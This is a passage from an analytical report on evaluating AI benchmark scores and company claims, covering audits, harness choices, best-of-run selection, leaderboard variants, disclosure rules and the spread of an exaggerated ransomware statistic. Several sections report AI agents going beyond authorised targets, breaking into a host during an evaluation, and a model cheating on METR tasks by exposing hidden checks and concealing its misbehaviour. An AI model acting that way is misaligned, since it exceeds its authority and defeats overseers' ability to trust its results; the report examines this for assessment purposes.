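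The audit found about 82 faulty problems among the benchmark's 500, or at least 16%. The error rate among the audited problems does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the problems where errors were most likely. That choice also meant that the audit would mainly catch errors that make models seem worse than they are, because a check that accepts a bad repair would rarely show up among problems that models fail.

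OpenAI competes on SWE-bench Verified, so it had a stake in whether people kept using it. That is a reason to check the audit, which outsiders can do because the problems are public. Epoch AI, which does not sell models, also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. With FrontierMath, outsiders have to trust Epoch AI's account because the corrected problems are still private.

### Partial remedies

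The most direct remedy is a hold-out set kept by a neutral body. The set has to be large enough to reveal an advantage, and the developer should see neither the problem statements nor the answers. It also becomes less useful with each use, because testing a model on the developer's own servers sends the questions to the developer, who may keep a log. Epoch AI avoided this with one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by running it through another firm, but that firm's service failed so often that Epoch AI used only a random 100 of the 290 problems, which made the result less precise.

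A benchmark's neutrality depends partly on who funds it. OpenAI still supports FrontierMath, but Epoch AI's *Support us* also lists grants from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, including $70,000 in March 2025 to improve the benchmark. Outside funding for finding errors helps because a sponsor whose models compete on the benchmark then doesn't have to pay for that work.

Sample questions let readers judge style and difficulty. Epoch AI has published 12 of the 338 current problems. Even public samples can contain mistakes that take time to find. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected a sample problem whose statement was wrong, after several models had correctly answered the question as written. Samples would be better evidence of quality if an outsider drew them at random. Because 42% of the old problems had errors, a random dozen would have included at least one flawed problem more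 than 99% of the time. A dozen that the benchmark's keeper picked is much weaker evidence, because the keeper may have chosen from the most carefully checked problems.

Expert review under a confidentiality agreement can cover every question, and it suits tests that can't be published. But errors remained in FrontierMath for a year and a half, even though professional mathematicians wrote it. Checking a problem properly means solving it again, which can take days, and few people will do that for work they can't discuss. Reviewers should at least be free to publish how many questions they checked, how many were wrong, and who paid them.

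A keeper can also prove that it has not quietly changed the questions. It puts each question through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code and gives a completely different code if a single character changes. In symbols,

$$c_i = H(q_i \,\|\, a_i \,\|\, r_i)$$

where *q* is the question, *a* the answer, *r* a long random number, and the bars mean joining the three together. The keeper publishes the codes before anyone takes the test. When it later reveals a question, anyone can repeat the calculation and compare.

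The random number is essential for a test like FrontierMath, where many answers are whole numbers. Without it, a company that had a question's statement could try millions of possible answers until one produced the published code. Hashes also don't improve the quality of the questions. They would have proved that the flawed problems were unchanged, and the keeper would have had to issue new codes for all 135 corrections.

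Releasing a benchmark's questions after it is retired lets everyone inspect them, but too late for anyone who relied on the scores while they were current. FrontierMath Tier 4 is an obvious candidate for release now that it no longer separates the best models. Its scores were current for about a year, so the delay would be tolerable. However, Epoch AI can't share the commissioned problems with others unless OpenAI agrees in writing.

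Some test makers avoid the need for secrecy by using questions that nobody can answer yet. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 open problems from a public list and requires a model to produce a proof that software can verify. A model cannot have memorised a solution that did not exist when it was trained. Once solutions appear, later models may learn them, so Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* proposes dropping problems solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. This works only while enough problems remain and developers accurately report when their training data ends.

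Even new or secret questions can overlap with old literature. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one unpublished Tier 4 problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. Epoch AI allows models to look up papers, so the solution was legitimate, but it is stronger evidence of the model's skill at searching than of its ability to derive the result.

### When the questions are dangerous

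Halden's biology questions could help an attacker, which is a better reason to withhold them than contamination. A test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen has to ask about the steps where people usually fail. Publishing the test with its answers would give attackers a guide to those steps, and even the questions alone would show them which problems to expect.

Cybersecurity tests carry a similar risk, but it is often temporary. OpenAI reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws during one of its evaluations, and that the company is disclosing them to the software's maintainers. The logs of that test will be much less dangerous once users have installed the fixes. Nobody can patch human biology in the same way, so releasing biology questions may never be safe, even after they are retired.

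The case for secrecy covers only the dangerous questions and answers, but a company can use it to withhold more. Halden could safely publish the number of questions, the broad topics, how it chose the 70% pass mark, how biologists scored on the same test, and how many attempts the model had. It could also release harmless questions of the same kind, such as how to rescue a failed experiment on baker's yeast. It could let biologists with security clearance, whom Halden neither chose nor paid, read the dangerous questions and publish a judgement on whether the test measures laboratory skill. Without that, an assessor can report only that Halden's model passed a test that Halden considers relevant.

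## Company test results and system cards

Before announcing a test score, a company chooses the model version, the harness, the number of attempts, the grading rule, which rival scores to show for comparison, and which results to publish. It can make each choice honestly and still mislead readers, because companies rarely report these choices alongside the headline score.

### Versions and attempts

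For tests of dangerous skills, the most important detail about the tested version is whether its safeguards were on. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will fail a biology test even if it could answer every question with its safeguards off. A low score with safeguards on is therefore weak evidence about what someone could get from the model by bypassing them.

The number of attempts matters most for tests like Halden's software benchmark. Halden's model repaired 41% of the faults on the first attempt and 62% within five. If every fault had been equally hard and the attempts independent, five attempts would have repaired 1 − 0.59<sup>5</sup>, or 93%. The actual increase was much smaller, so the model must repair some faults almost every time and others almost never. A few more attempts probably wouldn't repair most of the remaining faults, though a customer who saw only the 62% figure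 might expect them to.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reports that people can solve all the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September 2026, gives the model's scores in two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort.

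| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the context window. The model was also cheaper to run with the adapter, where the 99.9% result cost about $18,800, compared with about $26,100 for the 62.7% result in the Standard harness.

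ARC Prize's two headline figures are each the highest of six results. Choosing the highest makes little difference for the adapter, where the six results average 98.3%. The choice of harness matters far more, since Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Oddly, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little in the Standard harness. ARC Prize doesn't report margins of error, so readers can't tell whether this difference is due to chance.

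ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter measures how a model performs with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI had already argued for using its own features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), which showed its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring much higher once it could retain its reasoning and condense long conversations.

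OpenAI had an obvious interest in making that argument, but it is a fair one. Customers can use these features, and a harness that switches them off may disadvantage models that depend on them. An assessor should cite the adapter score when describing what the product can do and the Standard score when ranking companies.

### The choice of comparison

The comparison that spread in September set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and admits that the outlet's own launch story made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol. If OpenAI's features tripled Sol's score on these games too, Sol would get about 23% in the adapter, and Astra's score would be about four times as high. Astra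 is much better than Sol by any of these comparisons, but the widely repeated one makes its score look about 13 times as high.

The opening of OpenAI's announcement gives the 99.9% without naming a harness. The Japanese edition also misattributes the testing. In the English version, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls Astra the best model "we've ever tested". The translator took "we" to mean OpenAI, so the Japanese text describes Astra as the best model OpenAI has tested and says it beat a human baseline "set by OpenAI". ARC Prize set that baseline, using about 500 members of the public. An assessor working from the Japanese text would therefore record a third-party result as OpenAI's own.

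The same announcement compares Sol and Astra on a test that OpenAI built after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. The test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards" and Astra 0% of the time. It is unclear from the sentence reporting these rates whether Astra's safeguards were off too, or how many runs there were. Zero cases in 50 runs would be consistent with a true rate as high as 6%, and zero in 1,000 runs with a rate as high as 0.3%.

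A score of 0% can also be a bad sign. METR (2026) tested Sol in June and found that it sometimes cheated and concealed its misbehaviour. METR was partly reassured because the misbehaviour was easy to see and OpenAI had reported incidents of its own. But it warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra's 0% is equally consistent with that possibility and with OpenAI's explanation that Astra is its best-aligned model, so the score alone can't distinguish between them.

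Comparisons between models are easier to judge when the company publishes the standard error. R&D World reports that Anthropic did this in September for a test of scientific research tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, Claude Opus 5 29.0%, Claude Fable 5 24.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4%, with a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model. Fable 5.1's lead over the others is therefore well beyond what chance would explain. Fable 5's lead over Sol is only 2.3 points, less than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

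### When the model cheats

METR's test of Sol shows how much a scoring rule can matter. METR was trying to measure Sol's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions, and that code revealed the secret checks. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

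| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

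Counting cheating as failure suits readers who want to know what the model does when it follows instructions, but it may underrate Sol, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting it as success gives Sol the same credit for breaking the marking system as for completing weeks of programming. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work.

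METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, so this third-party judgement rests partly on first-party results. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so another tester could apply the same marking rule and get a different horizon.

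### The arithmetic of selection

A company can also run a test several times and publish the best result. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 50 questions right. The standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{50}}\approx 0.071$$

or 7.1 points, so a single honest run will often be several points off. The best of several runs is too high on average. For ten independent runs it lies about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, which is 10.9 points, so the company can expect to announce 61% for a model whose true rate is 50%.

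| Runs | Expected excess, 50 questions | Expected excess, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 8.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 10.9 points | 3.4 points |
| 20 | 13.2 points | 4.2 points |
| 50 | 15.9 points | 5.0 points |

A larger test would help more than a ban on repeated runs, because outsiders can count the questions on a test but can't see how many times a company ran it privately.

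These figures are for a model that has a 50% chance of getting each question right on every run, which is close to the worst case. If the model always gets 20 of the 50 questions right, always gets 20 wrong and has a 50% chance on the other ten, the standard error between runs falls to 3.2 points, and the best of ten runs is about 4.9 points too high. An assessor can't calculate the excess without knowing how consistent the model is, which the company can work out from its logs.

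Choosing between different models is harder to judge than choosing between runs, because the winning model is probably somewhat better than the others, but its score is probably also partly due to luck. The company can correct for that luck by testing the chosen model again on fresh questions and publishing the second score.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs it, converts the votes into ratings. The chance that model A beats model B depends on the gap between their ratings:

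$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes. A lead of ten means winning 51.4%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined several datasets covering two million votes and 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants on the site, but only the released version's score became public. Meta tested 27 such variants before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Including the site's separate leaderboard for images brings Meta's total to 43.

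To test how much this could help, they submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the 17-point gap between the identical models is ordinary noise because their margins of error overlap. This is right, because the margins are about 21 points either way. But the reply does not answer the criticism that a company with many variants can choose the one that scored highest by chance.

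The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent simulation results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that the simulation's spread was arbitrary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes come in.

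A rough calculation supports LMArena on how much choosing the best of several variants inflates a rating. With 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about eight points. The best of 27 identical variants would be rated about 16 points too high, which corresponds to winning 52.3% of votes instead of 50%.

However, the effect may take longer to disappear than LMArena suggests. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. If the rating pools old and new votes equally, about half of the excess, or eight points, would remain after those votes. According to Stanford HAI (2026), the top three companies had ratings of 1,503, 1,495 and 1,494 in March 2026. A difference of eight points could decide which company comes first, but it would barely change what an assessor should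 write about how good the models are.

LMArena denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues saw no private variants from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew they could test privately. They want LMArena to publish every score, including those of variants that a company abandons, and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address selective reporting of scores. He adds that publishing the hidden scores would help people see how well companies are building useful models.

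Several of the study's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. LMArena also has a stake, because it needs people to trust its rankings. The study, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with an abstract that attributes the 27 variants to "one provider". An assessor who cited only that abstract would leave out that the provider was Meta.

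### Measures that companies define themselves

Some of the most quoted figures about AI don't come from benchmarks. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings behind these figures.

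Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from inside AI companies can. That is true, but relying on this evidence leaves each company to define the measure, collect the data and decide when to publish.

The reported 26% share of Claude-led work could easily be too low. Overcounting is a smaller concern, because if Anthropic's rater often mistook human-led work for Claude's, it would have done so in February too, when it labelled less than 1% of the work as Claude-led. A rater that wrongly labels 1% of human-led work and recognises 90% of Claude-led work would report 26% if the true share were about 28%. If it recognised only half of Claude-led work, the true share would be about 51%.

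But this reasoning fails if the rater or the records changed between the two months. A newer Claude might give the same log a higher rating, or the logs might contain more of Claude's own descriptions of its work. Anthropic could test this by asking outside raters to rate a few hundred tasks from both months without knowing which month each came from. With 400 tasks from August, the standard error would be about two points.

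*When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. The Decoder's headline about the same publication gives "over 90%". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrects a social media post that misreported the 80% as a share of the company's engineers.

Neither percentage is a measure of speed. If AI removes a fraction *f* of the hours that a project needs, the project goes

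$$S=\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times as fast. Suppose engineers used to spend 40% of their time writing code, and Claude now does 80% of that writing at no cost in human time. Then *f* is 0.32, and the work goes about 1.5 times as fast. Any time spent reviewing Claude's code reduces this, and The Decoder reports that human review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. The company's own risk report of August 2026 is consistent with this. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its research was significantly faster because of AI but that it did not believe the work was going twice as fast.

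Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them. METR doubts that such answers are reliable. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys.

Google reports the share of its new code that AI generates. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* gives 25% for October 2024, 50% for autumn 2025 and 75% for April 2026. The April 2026 figure comes from Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*, a post for a conference at which Google sells AI tools to businesses. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes his full claim that the code is AI-generated and approved by engineers. The headline of Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated*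 (2026) leaves out the engineers' approval.

People at Google may still be writing as much code as they did in 2024, even though the reported AI share has risen from 25% to 75%. If they write 100 lines a day, the AI share is about 25% when AI adds 33 lines and 75% when it adds 300. The rise could also reflect a change in what counts as AI-generated, for example if the early figure mostly counted suggestions that finish a line and the later one counted whole files written by agents. An assessor should quote such a figure with the company's definition or, if she can't find one, write that the company has not given it. She also shouldn't rank Anthropic's 80% above Google's 75%, because Anthropic's figure is a share of merged code and Google's is a share of new code.

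### What "cannot rule out" means

A developer that tests for dangerous skills is often trying to show that its model lacks them. If the developer tries hard to get the model's best performance and the model still fails an easy test, the developer can rule the skill out. If the model passes, the developer may report that it "cannot rule out" the skill, meaning that the test neither shows that the skill is absent nor shows that the model can do harm.

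Suppose Halden's biology test had 50 questions and the model got 37 right. That is 74%, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 84%. The pass mark of 70% lies inside the interval, so Halden can't be confident whether the model's true rate is above or below it. Even a true rate of 84% on written questions wouldn't show whether the model could help a novice in a laboratory.

The phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. One company might use it when it thinks the danger is 60% likely and another when it thinks 5%. A company that tests very little can truthfully use it about almost any danger. An assessor who reads the phrase should therefore report which tests the company ran and which results would have let it rule the danger out, rather than write that the model "can" help someone build a weapon.

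METR made a stronger claim about Sol. It wrote that it did not believe Sol met OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, even though its own measurement had failed. It based this judgement on other evidence, which a reader can dispute.

### Standards for reporting tests

Several groups of researchers have proposed lists of what a developer should disclose. The most detailed one for dangerous skills is STREAM, which covers benchmarks on chemical and biological skills. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The table gives examples from STREAM's six headings and applies them to Halden's announcement.

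| Heading | What the developer should report | Halden's biology result |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Results that would rule the skill in or out; a sample question and answer | A pass mark, with no reason for it and no sample |
| Construction and scoring | Number and type of questions, who graded them, quality control | Staff wrote the questions |
| Elicitation | Exact version, active safeguards, methods used to get the best answers | Missing |
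| Performance | Average or maximum, uncertainty, number of runs, other test conditions | One score |
| Baseline | How people did on the test, or why a comparison was not feasible | Missing |
| Interpretation | What would overturn the conclusion, time allowed to study the results before release, notable disagreements | Missing |

The disclosures requested under the "interpretation" heading are the most unusual. An assessor would know much better how seriously to take a system card's conclusion if the card stated how many days staff had to study the results and whether any of them disagreed. Companies have good reasons to be uncomfortable with these disclosures, and this is probably the part they are least likely to adopt.

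McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details could help attackers. They suggest that the developer give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. They also stress that STREAM grades the reporting, not the test. Halden could meet every criterion with an irrelevant set of questions, although readers could then see that the questions were irrelevant.

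Other proposals cover tests of any kind. *Audit Cards* (2025) is a checklist for reporting the context of an evaluation, meant to supplement system cards. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary for each model that lists the languages and kinds of input tested, each benchmark with its scoring method and prompts, the safety results, and any outside risk assessment.

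Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in cards for three models from public documents. Google's material on Gemini Flash 2.0 had 13 benchmark scores, but the team could not establish the scoring method or the prompting for any of them. The release blog for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base reported training in 119 languages without clearly stating which had been tested, and the team worked out from the benchmarks that 63 had. They found no specific safety results for either model. OLMo 2, whose developer is unusually open, had one safety score averaged over six datasets, so a reader could not tell whether the model did badly on any one risk. None of the three cards has an outside risk assessment. Three models are too few to estimate how often such information is missing in general.

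### How much companies disclose

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured disclosure on a much larger scale. They gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers. They then used software to check which details came with each result.

For an ordinary benchmark, their test of reproducibility requires only two settings to be reported, the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's answers are. At least one required detail was missing for 96.5% of the results. For tests of AI agents, the evaluation's plan and limits were always missing. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for.

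For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outside tester had reported a score. Developers' entries in the database included 0.0% of the basic reproducibility details, compared with 16.6% for outside testers, which is also poor. This is the most direct evidence that companies disclose less than outside testers. However, the true figure for developers is probably above zero, because they may have published details in system cards that nobody entered in the database.

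Of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had a score from only one party, usually an outsider such as a leaderboard. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety ones. The main concern for assessors is that parties rarely repeat each other's tests.

When organisations did report the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences are due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for. Two correctly conducted runs of a model with a true rate of 50% would differ by more than five points about 60% of the time on a 50-question test, and about 11% of the time on a 500-question test. Without the number of questions, readers can't tell how many of the 94 differences came from a different harness or a mistake.

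The collection is also incomplete and overrepresents English-language benchmarks and the largest models. The study's totals differ between the abstract (101,843 results and 10 interviews) and the main text (101,955 results and 12 interviews). These discrepancies don't affect the conclusions, but anyone who cites the totals should specify which version of the study they used.

### Disclosure laws

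California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. When they release a new model of this kind, they must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They may withhold trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify what they leave out.

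SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from these models, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers. The rule could apply to a company that hid a failed safety test, but not to Halden's 62% score on software repair, because that score doesn't concern catastrophic risk. Exaggerated claims about ordinary skills fall under general laws on deceptive advertising and misleading investors. SB 53 probably wouldn't cover Halden's model anyway, because its estimated training compute of 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is below the threshold.

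New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to publish a safety protocol and barred them from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in the documents the act required. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, so assessors should check the final text before relying on the earlier wording, especially the word "knowingly", which makes a violation harder to prove.

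The European Union's lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would probably cover Halden. As Dhar and colleagues note, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate and adversarially test general-purpose models with systemic risk. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before release, with its evaluation results and samples of its outputs. The act also allows fines for giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information.

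This is far more than SB 53 requires, and it includes some of what STREAM recommends. But under the code, companies send the full report to the AI Office and are expected to publish only a summary, and only where that is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Experts writing an assessment would therefore have to work from the summary, unless the company or the AI Office agreed to show them more.

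## Press releases, vendor studies and repeated citations

Few people who hear about Halden's 62% will open the system card. Most will get the figure from a press release or a news story based on one. Researchers have measured what happens to scientific claims as they pass through press releases and into the news, but in health research rather than AI.

### What press releases do to a claim

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities in 2011, the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories that followed. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: stronger advice than the article gave, causal claims where the article reported a weaker link, and claims about people where the researchers had studied animals or cells.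 Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the work with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015.

| Kind of exaggeration | Share of releases, 2011 | Share of news after an exaggerated release / after a faithful one, 2011 | Share of releases, 2014–15 | Share of news after an exaggerated release / after a faithful one, 2014–15 |
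|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% / 17% | 51% | 49% / 60% |
| Cause | 33% | 81% / 18% | 27% | 82% / 16% |
| Animals to people | 36% | 86% / 10% | 21% | 72% / 9% |

At the 2011 rates, roughly 70% of the news stories that overstated a causal claim followed a press release that had already overstated it. Scientists approve most university press releases before publication, so Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists largely responsible.

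The result for advice did not hold up, perhaps because of how the researchers defined exaggeration. If a study linked chocolate to better health and the press officer added a reminder not to eat too much, the reminder counted as exaggerated advice.

These are correlations, and a press officer and a journalist could misread the same article independently. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) therefore ran an experiment, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine British press offices sent them 312 health releases before publication. The researchers randomly assigned each release to receive suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, a suggested sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, both, or only a change to an irrelevant word. The press offices could refuse any suggestion.

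News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had set out to improve the wording of press releases and 52% when they had not. The gain is small, but the releases themselves barely differed because many press officers were already careful. Among releases on observational studies, 76% of headlines were suitably cautious in the groups assigned better wording and 70% in the others. When Adams and colleagues ignored the random groups and compared releases by their final wording, the gap in news headlines grew to 60% against 32%, though this is again only a correlation. When a release included a statement about cause and effect, 20% of the news stories that followed included one too, compared with fewer than 1% when the release had none.

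Careful wording did not reduce news coverage in this trial, where 55% of releases reached the news with or without the attempt to improve their wording. The two earlier studies also found no significant advantage for exaggerated releases, but those releases did better in all six of the studies' comparisons, by between 1 and 12 percentage points. If exaggeration made no difference and the comparisons were independent, that would happen about one time in 64. A Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues describe found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage. Exaggeration probably increases coverage, but the effect seems modest.

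Publicity about overstatement in press releases may have reduced it a little. According to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, 28% of the relevant releases made overstated causal claims in 2014 and 13% did in 2015, after the first study came out. The margins of error overlap, and the fall may have had other causes.

The percentages don't apply to AI companies. The university releases in these studies described peer-reviewed articles, so the researchers could compare the two. Halden's release may be the only public account of its test, so nobody outside the company could measure how much it exaggerates. But journalists probably treat company releases in much the same way, repeating claims as strongly as the release states them and leaving out the caveats. An assessor who finds an exaggerated headline about AI should check the company's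 release before blaming the newspaper.

### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) linked AI to about 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The working paper came out in April 2025 under the name of Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's (MIT) business school. Two of the four authors worked there, and the other two at the company Safe Security, which one of them had co-founded.

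Safe Security sells an AI-driven product for measuring cyber risk, and the paper urges organisations to adopt AI to manage that risk. Gooding (2025), who covered the dispute for the security company Socket, reports that companies pay to collaborate with the MIT programme on working papers.

Those interests are a reason to check the number, and anyone with the paper could have started by adding up its tables. In the body of the paper, Siegel and colleagues link 80.83% of recorded attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", but in the summary this becomes "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". The first claim is about who carried out the attacks, and the second is about how they did it.

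The percentage comes from dividing 2,272 attacks by 2,811. The paper lists attack counts for eight criminal groups, from LockBit's 815 to Funksec's 74, and these add up to 2,272. So Siegel and colleagues apparently counted every attack by a group they considered to be using AI, whether or not anyone had seen AI in that attack.

Siegel and colleagues present 2,811 as the total number of recorded ransomware events, but a later table gives 2024 figures for ten groups that also add up to exactly 2,811. The table covers the eight groups behind the 80% figure plus Play, with 340 attacks, and Medusa, with 199. The 80% therefore seems to be the eight groups' share of attacks by these ten groups, with all other ransomware left out. Siegel and colleagues also call all ten groups "AI associated", so by that label the share should have been 100%.

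Security researchers mostly criticized the AI label. Gooding points out that the paper has no dataset and no definition of an AI-enabled attack, and that the advisories it cites from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, don't mention AI. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher who monitors many of the groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He noted that it even describes Emotet, malicious software that had been defunct for years, as AI-driven.

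This criticism does not show that the true share is close to zero. Several practitioners reported that they had never seen an AI ransomware incident, but an investigator often can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the email that let the attackers in. Gooding herself cites a report from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that describes criminals using AI for phishing emails and cloned voices. An assessor in 2025 could have written that criminals used AI for some tasks, but had no sound figure for the share of ransomware attacks that used AI.

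MIT Sloan took the paper down and left a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* quotes Siegel's reply that the main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it". This position is reasonable, but the "80%" in the paper's title implies that AI use in ransomware has already been measured.

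MIT Sloan had also promoted the figure in its own article. Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware* reports that the article was originally titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". The article is still online as Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, with an editor's note that MIT Sloan has removed references to a working paper. The note doesn't mention the 80% figure, so a reader who returns to check it won't learn from the note that it was in doubt.

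### How the number spread

By then the figure had appeared elsewhere. Çelebi (2025), in *MIT Sloan*, and Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, reported it on 11 September. It was also in TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, Mugglehead's *Eight out of 10 latest ransomware attacks are AI-powered, MIT says* and Expedient's *The AI Paradox* (2025), a post on a technology vendor's website. The table shows how the claim and its attribution changed.

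| Where it appears | The claim | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues, main text | Groups that use AI carried out 80.83% of recorded attacks | The four authors |
| Siegel and colleagues, summary | AI drives 80% of attacks | The four authors |
| Çelebi | 80% of attacks rely on AI | MIT Sloan and Safe Security, but only MIT Sloan in the headline |
| Sivesind | AI powered 80.83% of the attacks studied | The MIT programme and Safe Security |
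| TechRadar | AI powered 80% of the attacks studied | MIT Sloan and Safe Security |
| Mugglehead | AI makes possible 80% of the world's latest attacks | MIT |
| Expedient | 80% of current attacks use AI | MIT Sloan |

The claim changed most within the paper itself, between the main text and the summary, much as Sumner and colleagues found with university press releases. Later writers extended it from a set of recorded attacks to all attacks worldwide. Some also omitted the vendor's name, so the claim appeared to come only from a business school with no obvious stake in the answer.

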